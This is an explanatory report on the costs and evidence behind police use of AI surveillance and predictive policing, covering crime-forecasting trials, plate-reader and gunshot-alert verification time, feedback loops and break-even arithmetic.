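# Police use of AI surveillance and predictive policing once errors, lawsuits and staff time are counted

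## The tools and what a full count of their costs includes

Police surveillance and prediction software turns crime records, camera footage or sound into leads for officers. Some products forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Others match faces or licence plates, flag gunshots, search video or draft reports. American departments took up licence plate readers in the 2000s and crime-forecasting software from about 2010, and British forces have tried many of the same tools. Besides the subscription, a department pays for the hours officers and analysts spend checking the software's output, and a wrong match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person and a lawsuit. Whether a department gains from the software depends on all of this and on what else it could have done with the same money and staff.

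### What goes in and what comes out

Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime is likely. It uses the department's own records of the type, place and time of past crimes. It usually produces a map for each shift, marked with small boxes, often about 150 metres across, where patrols should spend their spare time. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the 1930s and to the assumption that crime will recur where it has occurred repeatedly.

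Person-based prediction ranks people by their estimated risk of offending or becoming a victim. It uses arrest histories, ages and similar facts to produce a score or risk band. Durham Constabulary in England used one such tool, HART, to help officers decide on police bail. Chicago had a list meant to identify people likely to be involved in violence.

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a string of numbers and measures how close that string is to others. Someone has to choose how close two strings must be to count as a possible match. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator looking into a crime submits an image of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop camera, and gets back a list of candidates from a database of known faces. Live facial recognition scans everyone who walks past a camera and alerts officers in real time when a face resembles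 one on a watchlist. British police use both.

Licence plate readers are cameras that photograph passing vehicles, read the plates and store them with the time and location. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the system can also compare each plate with "hot lists" of vehicles that police are looking for. Police can therefore search stored records after a crime and get real-time alerts on wanted vehicles. The police in Rossford, Ohio, list both uses on Flock Safety's *Rossford OH PD Transparency Portal*.

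Gunshot detection uses microphones on rooftops and lamp posts. Software compares when a bang reaches several of them to work out where it came from, and police receive the location. Some video analysis software searches footage for, say, a red van or a man with a rucksack. Other software scores officers' behaviour in body-camera recordings, a use that the National Policing Institute, a US research organisation, has studied. AI-drafted reports also start from body-camera recordings. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) shows one product that transcribes the footage straight into report-writing software. The officer then has to correct the draft and take responsibility for it.

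### How many departments use them

Licence plate readers have spread furthest. In 2013 an estimated 17% of US local police departments used them, according to Security Magazine. The Congressional Research Service cites federal survey figures showing that by 2020 every department serving more than a million residents used them, as did nearly 90% of sheriffs' offices with at least 500 deputies. Most American agencies, however, are small. Common Dreams reported in mid-2026 that the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against the cameras, puts one vendor, Flock Safety, at more than 5,000 police agencies, 80,000 to 100,000 devices and over 20 billion scans a month. The country has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so by that count Flock reaches more than a quarter of them.

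Michigan gives a better picture of ordinary departments. In spring 2024 CLOSUP (2025), a policy centre at the University of Michigan, surveyed local officials in places that fund their own policing, including all 83 counties. Route Fifty's *Survey* (2025) reports that 26% of agencies used plate readers, 10% used facial recognition and 3% used AI or other predictive tools. Yet Debra Horner, who manages the survey, also said that over a third of sheriffs and police chiefs were using predictive tools or would soon adopt them. That is hard to reconcile with the 3% figure unless most of that third were still planning to adopt the tools or local officials do not know about every tool their police use, both of which seem plausible.

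Outsiders cannot make even this rough count in Britain. Central government departments must publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use, but police forces do not have to. Jorgensen and colleagues identified only two such records from police forces as of 2025.

The evidence on gunshot detection, video analysis and report drafting is mostly lists and local examples. The *Atlas of Surveillance*, a public database from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, held more than 15,000 entries from over 6,000 jurisdictions in August 2026. It covers gunshot detection, cameras, drones and predictive policing, and its compilers call it "the tip of the iceberg". Officers in several New Jersey towns now rely on AI to draft incident reports, as News From The States describes in *As police increasingly embrace AI* (2026).

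The Atlas is meant to show which tools agencies have bought, not which ones officers use. Researchers at Florida State University asked police staff which tools they had used for investigations in the past year. In 2024, 96% had used some technology, most often body-worn cameras and plate readers. Facial recognition ranked last in the 2023 round. Security Today (2026) reported a vendor's survey in which 49% of US first responders used AI to support live video surveillance and facial recognition. That figure is a poor measure of how many agencies do so, because one big department can supply many respondents. The vendor also has a commercial interest in the result.

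Whether a department uses what it buys matters to any count of costs. A department that leaves a product idle pays the full subscription and gets no benefit, yet a purchase database lists it as an adopter. A department that has cancelled its contract also stays listed until somebody updates the entry.

### The yearly account

A department can put what a tool is worth to it in one year on a single line:

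yearly net value = benefits − (licence + alerts × hours per alert × hourly staff cost + expected cost of claims)

*Benefits* are the money value of crimes prevented, cases solved and staff hours saved. This term is the hardest to estimate because it requires putting a price on crimes that did not happen. *Licence* covers every cost that does not rise with the number of alerts: subscription, hardware, installation, training and audits. An *alert* is any machine output that police must act on or check. *Hours per alert* is the verification time, from when the alert appears until someone confirms or rejects it, including travel. *Hourly staff cost* is pay plus pension, insurance and overtime.

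The *expected cost of claims* is the chance of a claim in a given year multiplied by the cost of defending and settling it. A one-in-fifty chance of a $500,000 bill comes to $10,000 a year. Most years have no such bill, so this cost is easy to leave out.

The middle term looks different for each tool:

| Tool | What counts as an alert | Where the hours go |
|---|---|---|
| Place-based prediction | A box on the shift map | Patrolling the box |
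| Person-based prediction | A name with a high score | A visit, a referral or closer attention |
| Retrospective facial recognition | A candidate face | Comparing images and looking for independent evidence |
| Live facial recognition | A possible watchlist match | Stopping the person and checking identity |
| Licence plate reader | A hot-list hit | Rereading the plate and confirming the record |
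| Gunshot detection | A location | Driving there and searching |
| Video analysis | A flagged clip | Watching it |
| AI-drafted report | A draft | Reading and correcting it |

In computer purchasing, the total cost of ownership is the price of a product plus everything it takes to run it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) apply the term to prediction systems in public bodies in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. They include all the resources an organisation uses to formulate, develop and maintain a predictive model, which it could have put into some other change. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, advises agencies in its *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) to plan for integration, staff training, monitoring and technical fixes as well as the purchase. It also advises them to plan for community consultation where a system could affect people's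 liberty or rights.

The purchase price of a plate reader can be a misleading guide to its full cost. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of $15,000 to $20,000 for a new device, but as little as $50 per camera for software that reads plates on cameras a department already owns. Choosing the software doesn't reduce the cost of checking results, and that cost rises if the low price leads a department to put the software on ten times as many cameras.

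This account is limited to public money, from any public budget. If officers hold a driver at the roadside over a misread plate and the driver never sues, it counts only a few minutes of staff time and leaves out the harm to the driver. The Council on Criminal Justice tries to correct for this omission by advising agencies to treat efficiency gains as a weaker reason to adopt a tool if individuals bear the risk of error and lost privacy.

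### Compared with what

Police had methods for deciding where to patrol before they had forecasting software and would use them again without it, so a tool's benefit is its improvement over those methods. The Council on Criminal Justice tells agencies to "compare to alternatives, not to nothing," meaning the best other use of the same resources. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without the model, which is typically some mix of rules, priority categories and personal judgement.

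The obvious alternative to place-based prediction software is an analyst's map of last year's crimes. If the areas the software marks contain 100 of next month's burglaries, and the analyst's map, covering the same total area, contains 90, the software has added ten. A vendor who advertises the full 100 is taking credit for results the department could mostly get without the software.

Staff hours should be counted in the same way. An officer who spends an hour on alerts cannot spend it answering calls or interviewing witnesses, so the hourly wage understates the loss if that work was worth more than the wage. The wage can also overstate the loss, because an officer with nothing to do between calls gives up little by patrolling an area flagged by the software. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) examines a related trade-off in public programmes that look for the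 people in greatest need. It compares improving the predictive model with expanding the capacity to screen people, and the better model is not always the better investment. The paper does not deal with police, but a chief choosing between a forecasting contract and another analyst faces much the same choice.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

The work a tool creates for each useful result depends on three things. The base rate is how common the target is among everything the system scans. A false match is an alert on the wrong person or vehicle. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

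In a hypothetical town, cameras read 100,000 plates a day, roughly what 12 to 15 Flock cameras would produce at the average implied by the ACLU's figures. The remaining numbers are invented. One vehicle in 10,000 is on a hot list, so ten pass each day, and the system catches nine. It also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other vehicles, which makes 50 false matches. Officers therefore receive 59 alerts, of which nine are right, a precision of 15%. Most alerts are wrong even though the system correctly ignores 99.95% of ordinary vehicles, because ordinary vehicles far outnumber those on the hot list.

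If each check takes ten minutes and staff cost $60 an hour, the town spends $590 a day on checking, or more than $200,000 a year. Each correct alert costs about $66. On a road where wanted vehicles are ten times as common, the same cameras would produce 140 alerts a day, 90 of them correct. Precision would rise to 64% and the cost of a correct alert would fall to about $16, even though the technology had not improved.

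The same arithmetic applies to crime forecasts. Smaller boxes and shorter time windows make a prediction more useful to a patrol, but they leave very few crimes in any one box. Jorgensen and colleagues doubt the value of "real-time" hotspot methods partly for that reason. At national scale, even a very accurate system leaves many alerts to check. If every one of Flock's 20 billion monthly scans were checked against a hot list, one false match per million scans would mean 20,000 false alerts a month.

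An alert can also be wrong when the camera has read the plate correctly. The FBI refreshes the national hot-list data twice a day, so a car may keep triggering alerts for hours after its owner has recovered it. Because of such errors, a match alone does not give an officer grounds for arrest, according to the Congressional Research Service. The officer must first confirm that the information is accurate and current, so the department cannot save money by skipping the check.

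Past some point, extra alerts also add cost but very little benefit, because staff can't keep up with checking them. Liu and colleagues report that decision-makers who are already at capacity respond less to new alerts because they can't act on them. Their example of bulk alerts comes from hospitals, where outside testing of a widely used sepsis warning system found that it raised alerts on 18% of all patients and missed 67% of those who had sepsis.

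### Three views of the balance

Supporters believe these tools pay for themselves, because software does work that departments cannot hire enough people to do and one solved murder may justify many wasted checks. Critics believe the tools cost more than they return when the count includes checking, wrongful stops and settlements.

A third view is that departments rarely add up the full cost of these tools. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) lends this some support. It draws on an invitation-only meeting of leaders from 13 agencies, mostly on the West Coast, which Microsoft hosted and helped to pay for. It reports that 83% of the agencies had formally deployed an AI tool and that 44% had given nobody any training in AI. (Neither percentage fits a whole number of agencies out of 13, so they may be shares of the people attending.) The group was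 too small and selective to represent American policing, and Microsoft sells AI. The meeting did provide one useful example, of an agency that went back to the data behind a vendor's claims of success and found a fundamental flaw in the method. One participant warned that people who don't know what to look for will be fooled.

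## Whether crime predictions reduce enough crime to pay for themselves

Claims about crime forecasting are easier to check than most claims about police software, because several departments have let researchers test the forecasts in real patrols. A buyer needs to know how much the software improves on an analyst's choice of patrol areas, but not every trial measured that.

### From crime reports to patrol boxes

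PredPol, a Californian company that changed its name to Geolitica in 2021, sold one of the best-known forecasting products. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how it worked. When a crime report entered the department's records system, the software sent the date, time, address and crime type to a remote server, which turned the address into map coordinates. The server divided the city into 150-metre squares. At 4 a.m. each day it used the past 365 days of reports to recalculate the risk in every square and marked the 20 riskiest for each shift in each police division. Commanders printed the map and handed it out at roll call. Officers were supposed to go to the marked squares whenever they had time between calls.

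The calculation comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded, so crime has something like aftershocks too. This kind of model is called self-exciting, because each event raises the chance of more:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in box n at time t. The background rate, μₙ, is high if the box has had many crimes over the past year. The sum runs over all earlier crimes in the box, and tᵢ is the time of crime i. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, ω is the rate at which the extra risk fades, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

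Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, or one every hundred days, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1 (invented figures). The day after a burglary, the expected rate is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.028. That is nearly triple the background rate, but the chance of another crime in the box that day is still below 3%. A month later, the rate is back down to about 0.011.

Crime data don't show which crimes set off others, so the software has to estimate this. It starts with guesses for μ, θ and ω and uses them to calculate the probability that each crime was triggered by an earlier one. It then re-estimates the three quantities from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

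In the Southwest division of the Los Angeles Police Department, 97% of the boxes on the forecast map were still there the next day, and 62% were still there after 30 days. Most of the forecast therefore came from long-run crime levels, which a department can also see on a map of last year's crimes.

### What the Los Angeles trial measured

The main evidence for PredPol comes from a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, an analyst and the algorithm both marked a set of boxes on a map, and a random draw decided which set officers received. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew whose they had. The trial covered 510 days. Two of its authors had co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on the company's advisory board.

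The algorithm predicted where crimes would happen better than the analysts did. On the days when officers used its maps, 4.2% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles fell inside the boxes it marked, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' maps on the days when officers used those. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large (P = 0.0002). In two divisions of Kent Police in England, where officers never saw the predictions, the algorithm correctly predicted the location of 9.8% of crimes in one division and 6.8% in the other, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst.

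The Los Angeles analysts were not very strong competition, though. They chased recent incidents, and in Southwest only 27% of their boxes reappeared the next day. Marking the squares with the most crimes in the past week would have predicted 2.9% of Southwest's crimes, against 2.1% for the analyst and 4.7% for the algorithm on days when officers did not have its map. The gap between the weekly map and the analyst could easily be chance. The trial did not include a map of the whole previous year, the obvious cheap alternative to the algorithm's slow-moving boxes.

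Predicting which boxes crimes will occur in is useful only if patrols then prevent them. To measure this, Mohler and colleagues compared each day's crime count with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, 1,000 extra minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. The P-value was 0.022, meaning chance alone would produce a relationship at least that strong about 2% of the time. On analyst days, the estimated effect was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero (P = 0.364).

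At average patrol levels, patrols guided by the algorithm led to an estimated 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week. This is the widely quoted 7.4% reduction, compared with the level expected if officers spent no time in the boxes. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that evaluates crime programmes, rates the model "Promising" based on this trial, but it wrongly describes the 7.4% as a gain over patrols guided by analysts.

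The trial paper doesn't report a test of whether the algorithm's patrols prevented more crime than the analysts' patrols, but its published estimates allow a rough one. Per 1,000 minutes of patrol, the algorithm's patrols prevented an estimated 0.98 crimes and the analysts' patrols 0.47, with standard errors (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.43 and 0.51. The difference of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.67 and a P-value of roughly 0.44, so it is not statistically significant. Crime counts in the Foothill division were also nearly identical, with 346 of the targeted crimes on the 62 algorithm days and 347 on the 62 analyst days. The algorithm may still have had an advantage, because the estimated difference amounts to about 0.3 crimes a day, which is too small for a trial of this length to detect reliably.

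There is also reason to doubt the 7.4% figure. The random draw determined who chose the boxes, but not how long officers spent in them. Officers went when they had time to spare, which was less often on days with many calls. Some of the link between more patrol and less crime may therefore reflect the difference between quiet and busy days.

The size of the effect is hard to explain too. An average division had about 58 targeted crimes a week, and without patrols the algorithm's boxes in Southwest held 4.7% of the crime there. At that rate, an average division's boxes would contain fewer than three crimes a week, so patrols could not have prevented 4.3 unless they also deterred a good deal of crime outside the boxes. The researchers think they did, because an offender who sees a police car may avoid committing crimes for some time. When officers patrolled the Southwest boxes, the boxes' share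 of the division's crime fell only from 4.7% to 3.9%.

### Shreveport and Philadelphia

Shreveport, a medium-sized city in Louisiana, ran an experiment in 2012 with federal money. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated it for the research organisation RAND in 2014. Police analysts estimated the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month and coloured the squares orange or red if it was at least 40%. Three districts, picked at random from matched pairs, sent officers on overtime to the coloured squares. Three others also used overtime but sent officers to places where crimes had recently clustered. This is close to the comparison a buyer needs, because both groups got extra policing and differed mainly in how they chose where to send it.

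Compared with the same seven months of the previous year, property crime fell by an average of about 40 crimes in each prediction district and 24 in each comparison district. The difference was far from statistically significant. With only six districts, the experiment could reliably detect only a drop of around 30% or more, so it can't rule out a smaller but useful effect. One command's two districts saw a 35% monthly drop relative to their comparison districts in the first four months. The evaluators found this when they looked for patterns after the main result, and they warned against inferring a cause from it.

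The prediction districts spent 6–10% less than the comparison districts and used 5,233 officer hours, against 5,999. The lower spending is not much of an efficiency gain, because commanders had trouble finding officers willing and able to work the overtime, and monthly hours fell by almost two-thirds between August and September.

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared ways for officers to use crime forecasts. The forecasts came from HunchLab, which combined past crimes with information such as housing, schools and bus stops. The researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In one group, officers heard about the predicted areas at roll call. A second group also had a marked car that did little except patrol those areas, and a third had an unmarked car. The last group carried on as usual without the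 software. The property-crime phase lasted three months, and a second phase covered violent crime.

Marked cars had the best result. Property crime in and around the predicted squares was 31% lower than expected (P = 0.208), and over the following eight hours it was about 40% lower (P = 0.072). Neither result meets the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Neither telling officers about the areas nor sending unmarked cars made much difference. Violent crime counts were somewhat higher with marked cars, but the numbers were very small.

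The problem was again that crime was rare. In the districts without the software, about 40% of eight-hour shifts had no property crime anywhere in the district, yet the trial's rules required three predicted squares every day. Over 90 days, those five districts combined had only 68 property crimes in and around the predicted squares. If the marked-car districts would otherwise have had a similar number, a 31% reduction means about 21 crimes prevented. Five cars working eight hours a day for 90 days is 3,600 car-hours, or about 170 for each crime prevented.

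The trial's design also limited the software. It had to make predictions in quiet districts, and it shuffled its choices slightly because officers elsewhere had complained of boredom from returning to the same blocks. Ratcliffe and colleagues expect it to do better without those limits. They did not test whether boxes chosen by an analyst would have worked as well, so even a convincing fall in crime would have supported patrolling small areas in marked cars but would not have shown that a department needed HunchLab to do it.

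### Predicting people in Chicago and Milan

In a 2013 pilot of person-based prediction, Chicago police drew up a Strategic Subject List of 426 people they thought were at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. They referred these people to local commanders, who were supposed to take preventive action. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with others who had similar records. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for crimes that had already happened. CEBCP's *Individuals*, part of a university database of policing research, classes the evaluation as rigorous and records "no evidence of effect".

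That result also shows why arrests can be a poor check on a list of names. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil had complained on the blog mathbabe that Chicago police arrested people on their lists and then cited the share of arrested people who were on the lists as evidence of accuracy. She discussed the evaluation in *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect people or deter crime* (2016). Using a list this way can make it look more accurate without preventing any shootings, and can also lead to legal claims against the department. A programme in Pasco County, Florida, that targeted people it ranked as likely offenders led to a federal lawsuit.

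The strongest favourable evidence comes from Milan, where police used software called KeyCrime against commercial robberies. It combines victims' descriptions with camera footage to link robberies by the same people, then predicts what they will do next. The economist Giovanni Mastrobuoni explains in the Bangkok Post's *Algorithms are our next weapon in fighting crime* that Milan has two police forces with the same objectives and only one used the software, so he could compare the two.

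In *Crime is Terribly Revealing*, Mastrobuoni (2019) compares police forces in Milan with and without predictive software, treating access to it as close to random. He finds that the software raised the share of robberies police solved. Robbery rates also fell sharply relative to their earlier trend when the software was introduced, and he concludes that the benefits were large compared with the cost. The comparison between forces is more convincing than the fall in robbery rates, which other changes in Milan at the time could have caused.

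KeyCrime is designed to help officers arrest serial robbers, and an arrest can prevent all the robberies that person would have gone on to commit. PredPol marks boxes on a map for officers to patrol, and a patrol car in a box may only delay one burglary. The Milan study is therefore a good reason to take crime-linking software seriously, but it is little help in deciding whether a department should pay for patrol boxes.

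### What a match rate can and cannot show

Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, bought PredPol's software but hardly used it. That made it a good place to check the predictions, because patrols acting on them could not have prevented many of the predicted crimes. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with the city's crime reports. Each prediction named a place, a shift of more than 11 hours and a type of crime. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

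The software made about 80 predictions a day, but the city never recorded more than 22 crimes of all types in one day during the period. Most predictions would therefore have been wrong even if every crime had happened inside a predicted box.

The contract cost $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a one-year extension. The audit covered 297 days, which would cost about $16,700 at the first-year price. Each matched prediction therefore cost more than $167 in licence fees, or more than $126 at the extension price. Burglary predictions had a match rate of only 0.1%, so at the first-year price of about 71 cents per prediction, the department paid roughly $700 for each one that came true.

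These figures do not measure the cost of preventing a crime. A match means that a crime happened, so a patrol that deterred every predicted crime would leave a match rate of zero. A prediction with no match may be a false alarm or a crime that officers prevented. Telling these apart requires data on where officers went and a comparison with similar places they did not visit. The Markup asked 38 departments for patrol data, and only Plainfield supplied more than a day's worth. The reporters left out the 129 predicted locations that officers said they had visited, but including them made little difference.

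Predictions can still be useful when few of them match a reported crime. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm marked about 4,680 boxes on the days when officers did not have its map, and 46 crimes fell inside them. That is about one crime per hundred boxes, but around three and a half times as much crime as the boxes' share of the land area would suggest. Crime reports also miss many crimes, since Americans reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police in 2022.

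Plainfield's officers didn't patrol the boxes. Captain David Guarino told the reporters that the department rarely used the software, if at all, and that the money could have gone to its summer mentoring programme for young people. Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and loved the results. Guarino could not explain the claim. Because the department made so little use of the software, its yearly benefit was close to zero, however accurate the predictions were.

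### Feedback loops

The PredPol formula has no term for where officers have patrolled. If officers record more crime in a box only because they are there to see it, the extra reports raise the box's predicted risk, and officers are sent back. This feedback loop can turn a small difference in past policing into a large one. The danger is greatest for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession. Records of burglary and car theft depend less on patrols because victims report most of these crimes, though people in some neighbourhoods are less willing to call the police.

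Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared this effect across methods in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols. They tested a version of PredPol and two ordinary hot-spot maps, one based on the past month's crimes and the other on about a year's. Each simulated officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, so one officer would detect half the crimes there and three would detect 87.5%. In half the set-ups, the next day's allocation used only the crimes officers had detected. The rest also included a random 40% of all crimes, treated as reported by victims.

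The researchers ran eight set-ups, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without victim reports, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults. PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of them, measured as the share of crimes its officers detected. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five set-ups when measured by share of police, and in six when measured by police numbers relative to crime. In some cases White neighbourhoods were over-policed, whereas earlier work on Oakland found heavier policing of poor and minority areas.

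PredPol's advantage did not clearly last. By the final day, the map based on a year of data was the most accurate in six of the eight set-ups. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster than hot-spot policing and might do worse over a longer period. Their results are a little more mixed, because the racial gap in police share grew fastest under the one-month map in five set-ups. The one-year map generally changed most slowly.

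This weakens the argument that a department can avoid feedback loops by dropping the software and going back to hot-spot maps. Both methods use records that earlier patrols helped to create. The simulation can't show whether either method reduces crime, because its crimes happened on the same dates however many officers were nearby. The 50% detection rate was an assumption, and it seems high for burglary, where the offender has usually left before anyone notices. A department using either method should budget each year for checking whether its patrols are drifting towards places where police merely record more crime.

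### The staff who interpret the forecasts

PredPol automated the daily job of deciding where to place the boxes. Analysts in the Los Angeles trial spent 1.5 to 2 hours a day studying maps and reports before placing theirs, and the Kent analyst spent 3 to 4 hours. Saving an hour and three-quarters every day would free almost 640 hours a year. At the $29 an hour that Shreveport paid its analysts and administrators, that is about $18,600, nearly as much as Plainfield's first-year licence. A department saves this money only if it was already paying someone to draw new boxes every day, which it might not need to do given how little the algorithm's boxes moved.

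Predictive policing can also create work for staff. Shreveport's analysts made their forecasts by hand, and RAND estimated that the programme took between 291 and 873 extra hours of analyst and administrative time in seven months. Officers wanted more information than the coloured squares on the maps gave them, so the analysts added recent crimes, suspicious activity and the previous day's patrols. In one command, an analyst attended roll calls and helped choose which squares to visit. The evaluators judged that the department could keep up that amount of work for only about six months. Philadelphia's police assigned a senior analyst to the experiment for much of his working time.

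Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva spent 31 months observing intelligence officers in the Netherlands for *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022). The officers' job was to explain a crime-prediction algorithm's output to police managers. At first they mostly passed the predictions on. Later they tried to interpret them, which was difficult because they could not see how the algorithm had reached its results. Eventually they chose which predictions to present and replaced some with their own judgement, and the managers had little way of noticing.

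If the Dutch officers' judgement was better than the algorithm's, the police were crediting software with the work of skilled analysts. If it was worse, they were paying for information and then discarding it. In both cases, a department that budgets only for the licence omits the cost of the staff who interpret the forecasts.

In Shreveport, some patrol officers looked at newly printed maps and said they already knew where the hot spots were. They thought the value lay in having time to talk to residents and collect information. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that her officers often believed they could make similar predictions from experience. Opinion was more mixed in Philadelphia, where Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher rode along with officers for *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*. Some of those officers said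 the predictions had deepened their knowledge of the area. Maps may be most useful to officers who are new to a district.

### How many burglaries cover the bill

The break-even point depends on the cost of a burglary, the cost of patrol time and the licence fee. Mohler and colleagues put the cost of a burglary at $6,676 in 2013 dollars, counting the victim's losses, police and court costs, and the offender's lost earnings. Shreveport's officers cost about $32 an hour in 2012. Plainfield's first-year licence cost $20,500. These figures come from different cities and slightly different years, so a break-even estimate based on them is only rough.

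If a department would patrol hot spots anyway, the software's only extra cost is the licence. To cover that cost, it has to prevent just over three more burglaries a year than the analyst's map would. That is a small number for a busy police division, and it is the best argument for buying a cheap forecasting product.

If the patrols are new, police must prevent many more burglaries to cover the cost. In each Los Angeles division, officers spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the algorithm's boxes, or about 3,750 hours a year. At $32 an hour, that time costs $120,000, nearly six times the price of the licence. Together they cost about $140,000, as much as 21 burglaries. With two officers in each car, the total rises to about $260,000, as much as 39 burglaries.

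The trials imply very different answers about whether patrols can do this:

| Evidence | Patrol hours per crime prevented | Cost with one officer per car | Cost with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, link between patrol time and daily crime | 17 | $550 | $1,100 |
| Los Angeles, fall in crime inside the Southwest boxes | 150 | $4,800 | $9,600 |
| Philadelphia, marked cars | 170 | $5,400 | $10,900 |

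The 150-hour figure comes from the Southwest division, where 46 crimes occurred in the boxes over 117 days when patrols did not use the algorithm's map and 38 over 117 days when they did. That is eight fewer crimes for about 1,200 hours of patrol. The figure leaves out any crime prevented outside the boxes, and a difference of eight could easily be chance. The Philadelphia figure is just as uncertain and leaves out the possible benefit in the hours after each shift. Still, the two figures are quite close, whereas the 17-hour figure would require patrols to prevent more crime than the boxes contained.

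At 150 to 170 hours per crime, 3,750 hours of patrol would prevent 22 to 25 crimes a year. That is slightly more than the 21 needed to break even with one officer per car, but far fewer than the 39 needed with two. Most of the crimes in the Los Angeles trial were thefts from vehicles, which cost $3,812 each on the same scale, so a realistic mix of crimes would make it harder to break even. If only police and court costs are counted, preventing a burglary saves $4,465, and even that overstates the saving because a department pays the same salaries whether it investigates 300 burglaries or 299.

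The Los Angeles officers patrolled between calls, when their time may have been worth much less than $32 an hour. Philadelphia took officers and cars away from general duties, which may have slowed responses to calls elsewhere.

Plainfield's burglary predictions would not have paid for themselves even with perfect patrols. In Los Angeles, each box got an average of 31 minutes of patrol a day, which costs about $16.50 with one officer. At a match rate of 0.1%, a visit certain to stop any burglary in the box would save an average of $6.70. The match rate would have to be about 0.25% to cover the officer's time, but not the licence, unless the patrol also deterred burglars on the surrounding streets.

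## The staff time spent checking live alerts

Somebody has to check a live alert at once, even when staff are busy, because it may concern something happening now, whereas a visit to a patrol box can wait for a quiet half-hour. Gunshot detection is the best-measured case because several cities have recorded what officers found when they arrived. The main American product is ShotSpotter, made by a company now called SoundThinking.

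### From the microphone to the officer

New York has more than 2,000 ShotSpotter sensors. When they pick up a possible gunshot, software classifies the sound and a company employee reviews it, usually in less than a minute. Reviewers dismiss most sounds. If they think a sound was gunfire, they alert the police, who send a patrol car.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024, gives average times for each step of the response to gunshot alerts in June 2023. An alert reached the police 43 seconds after the sound, a dispatcher assigned officers 50 seconds later, and they arrived three minutes after that. Most of the staff time was spent at the scene, where officers stayed an average of 32 minutes when they could not confirm a shooting and 20 minutes when they decided there had not been one.

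A stricter reviewer could save officers many of these half-hours, but New York's contract gives the company little reason to be strict. It scores the system like this:

score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The target is 90%. In Manhattan in July 2022, the company sent 95 alerts, missed 7 shootings and wrongly dismissed 11 others, for a score of 84%. Another 67 false alerts would have raised the score to exactly 90%, because the formula counts every alert as a success. If the company misses the target in two months of a quarter, it owes the city a credit worth two weeks' fees for that borough, but it owes nothing for false alerts. The auditors did not accuse the company of inflating its score, but this scoring gives a reviewer who is unsure a good reason to send the alert.

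### How many alerts lead to evidence of a shooting

New York police received 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 to be unfounded (5%) and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). In the eight months the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%. Officers spent 427 hours in June at the scenes of alerts they did not confirm, or twice that if they went in pairs.

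The police department objected to this measure because it records only what officers find on the first visit. An alert stays unconfirmed even if a detective later finds video of the shooting. The department also pointed out that it pays no overtime for these visits, because officers already on patrol make them.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General reviewed 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 in *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021). Officers reported evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. Only 2.1% of alerts had a matching record of an investigatory stop, although a keyword search found another 1,366 stops that may have been connected to alerts.

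The Chicago investigators also found that some officers cited how often alerts occurred in an area as part of their reason for stopping or patting down people there. So even an alert that turns up nothing can affect how police treat residents.

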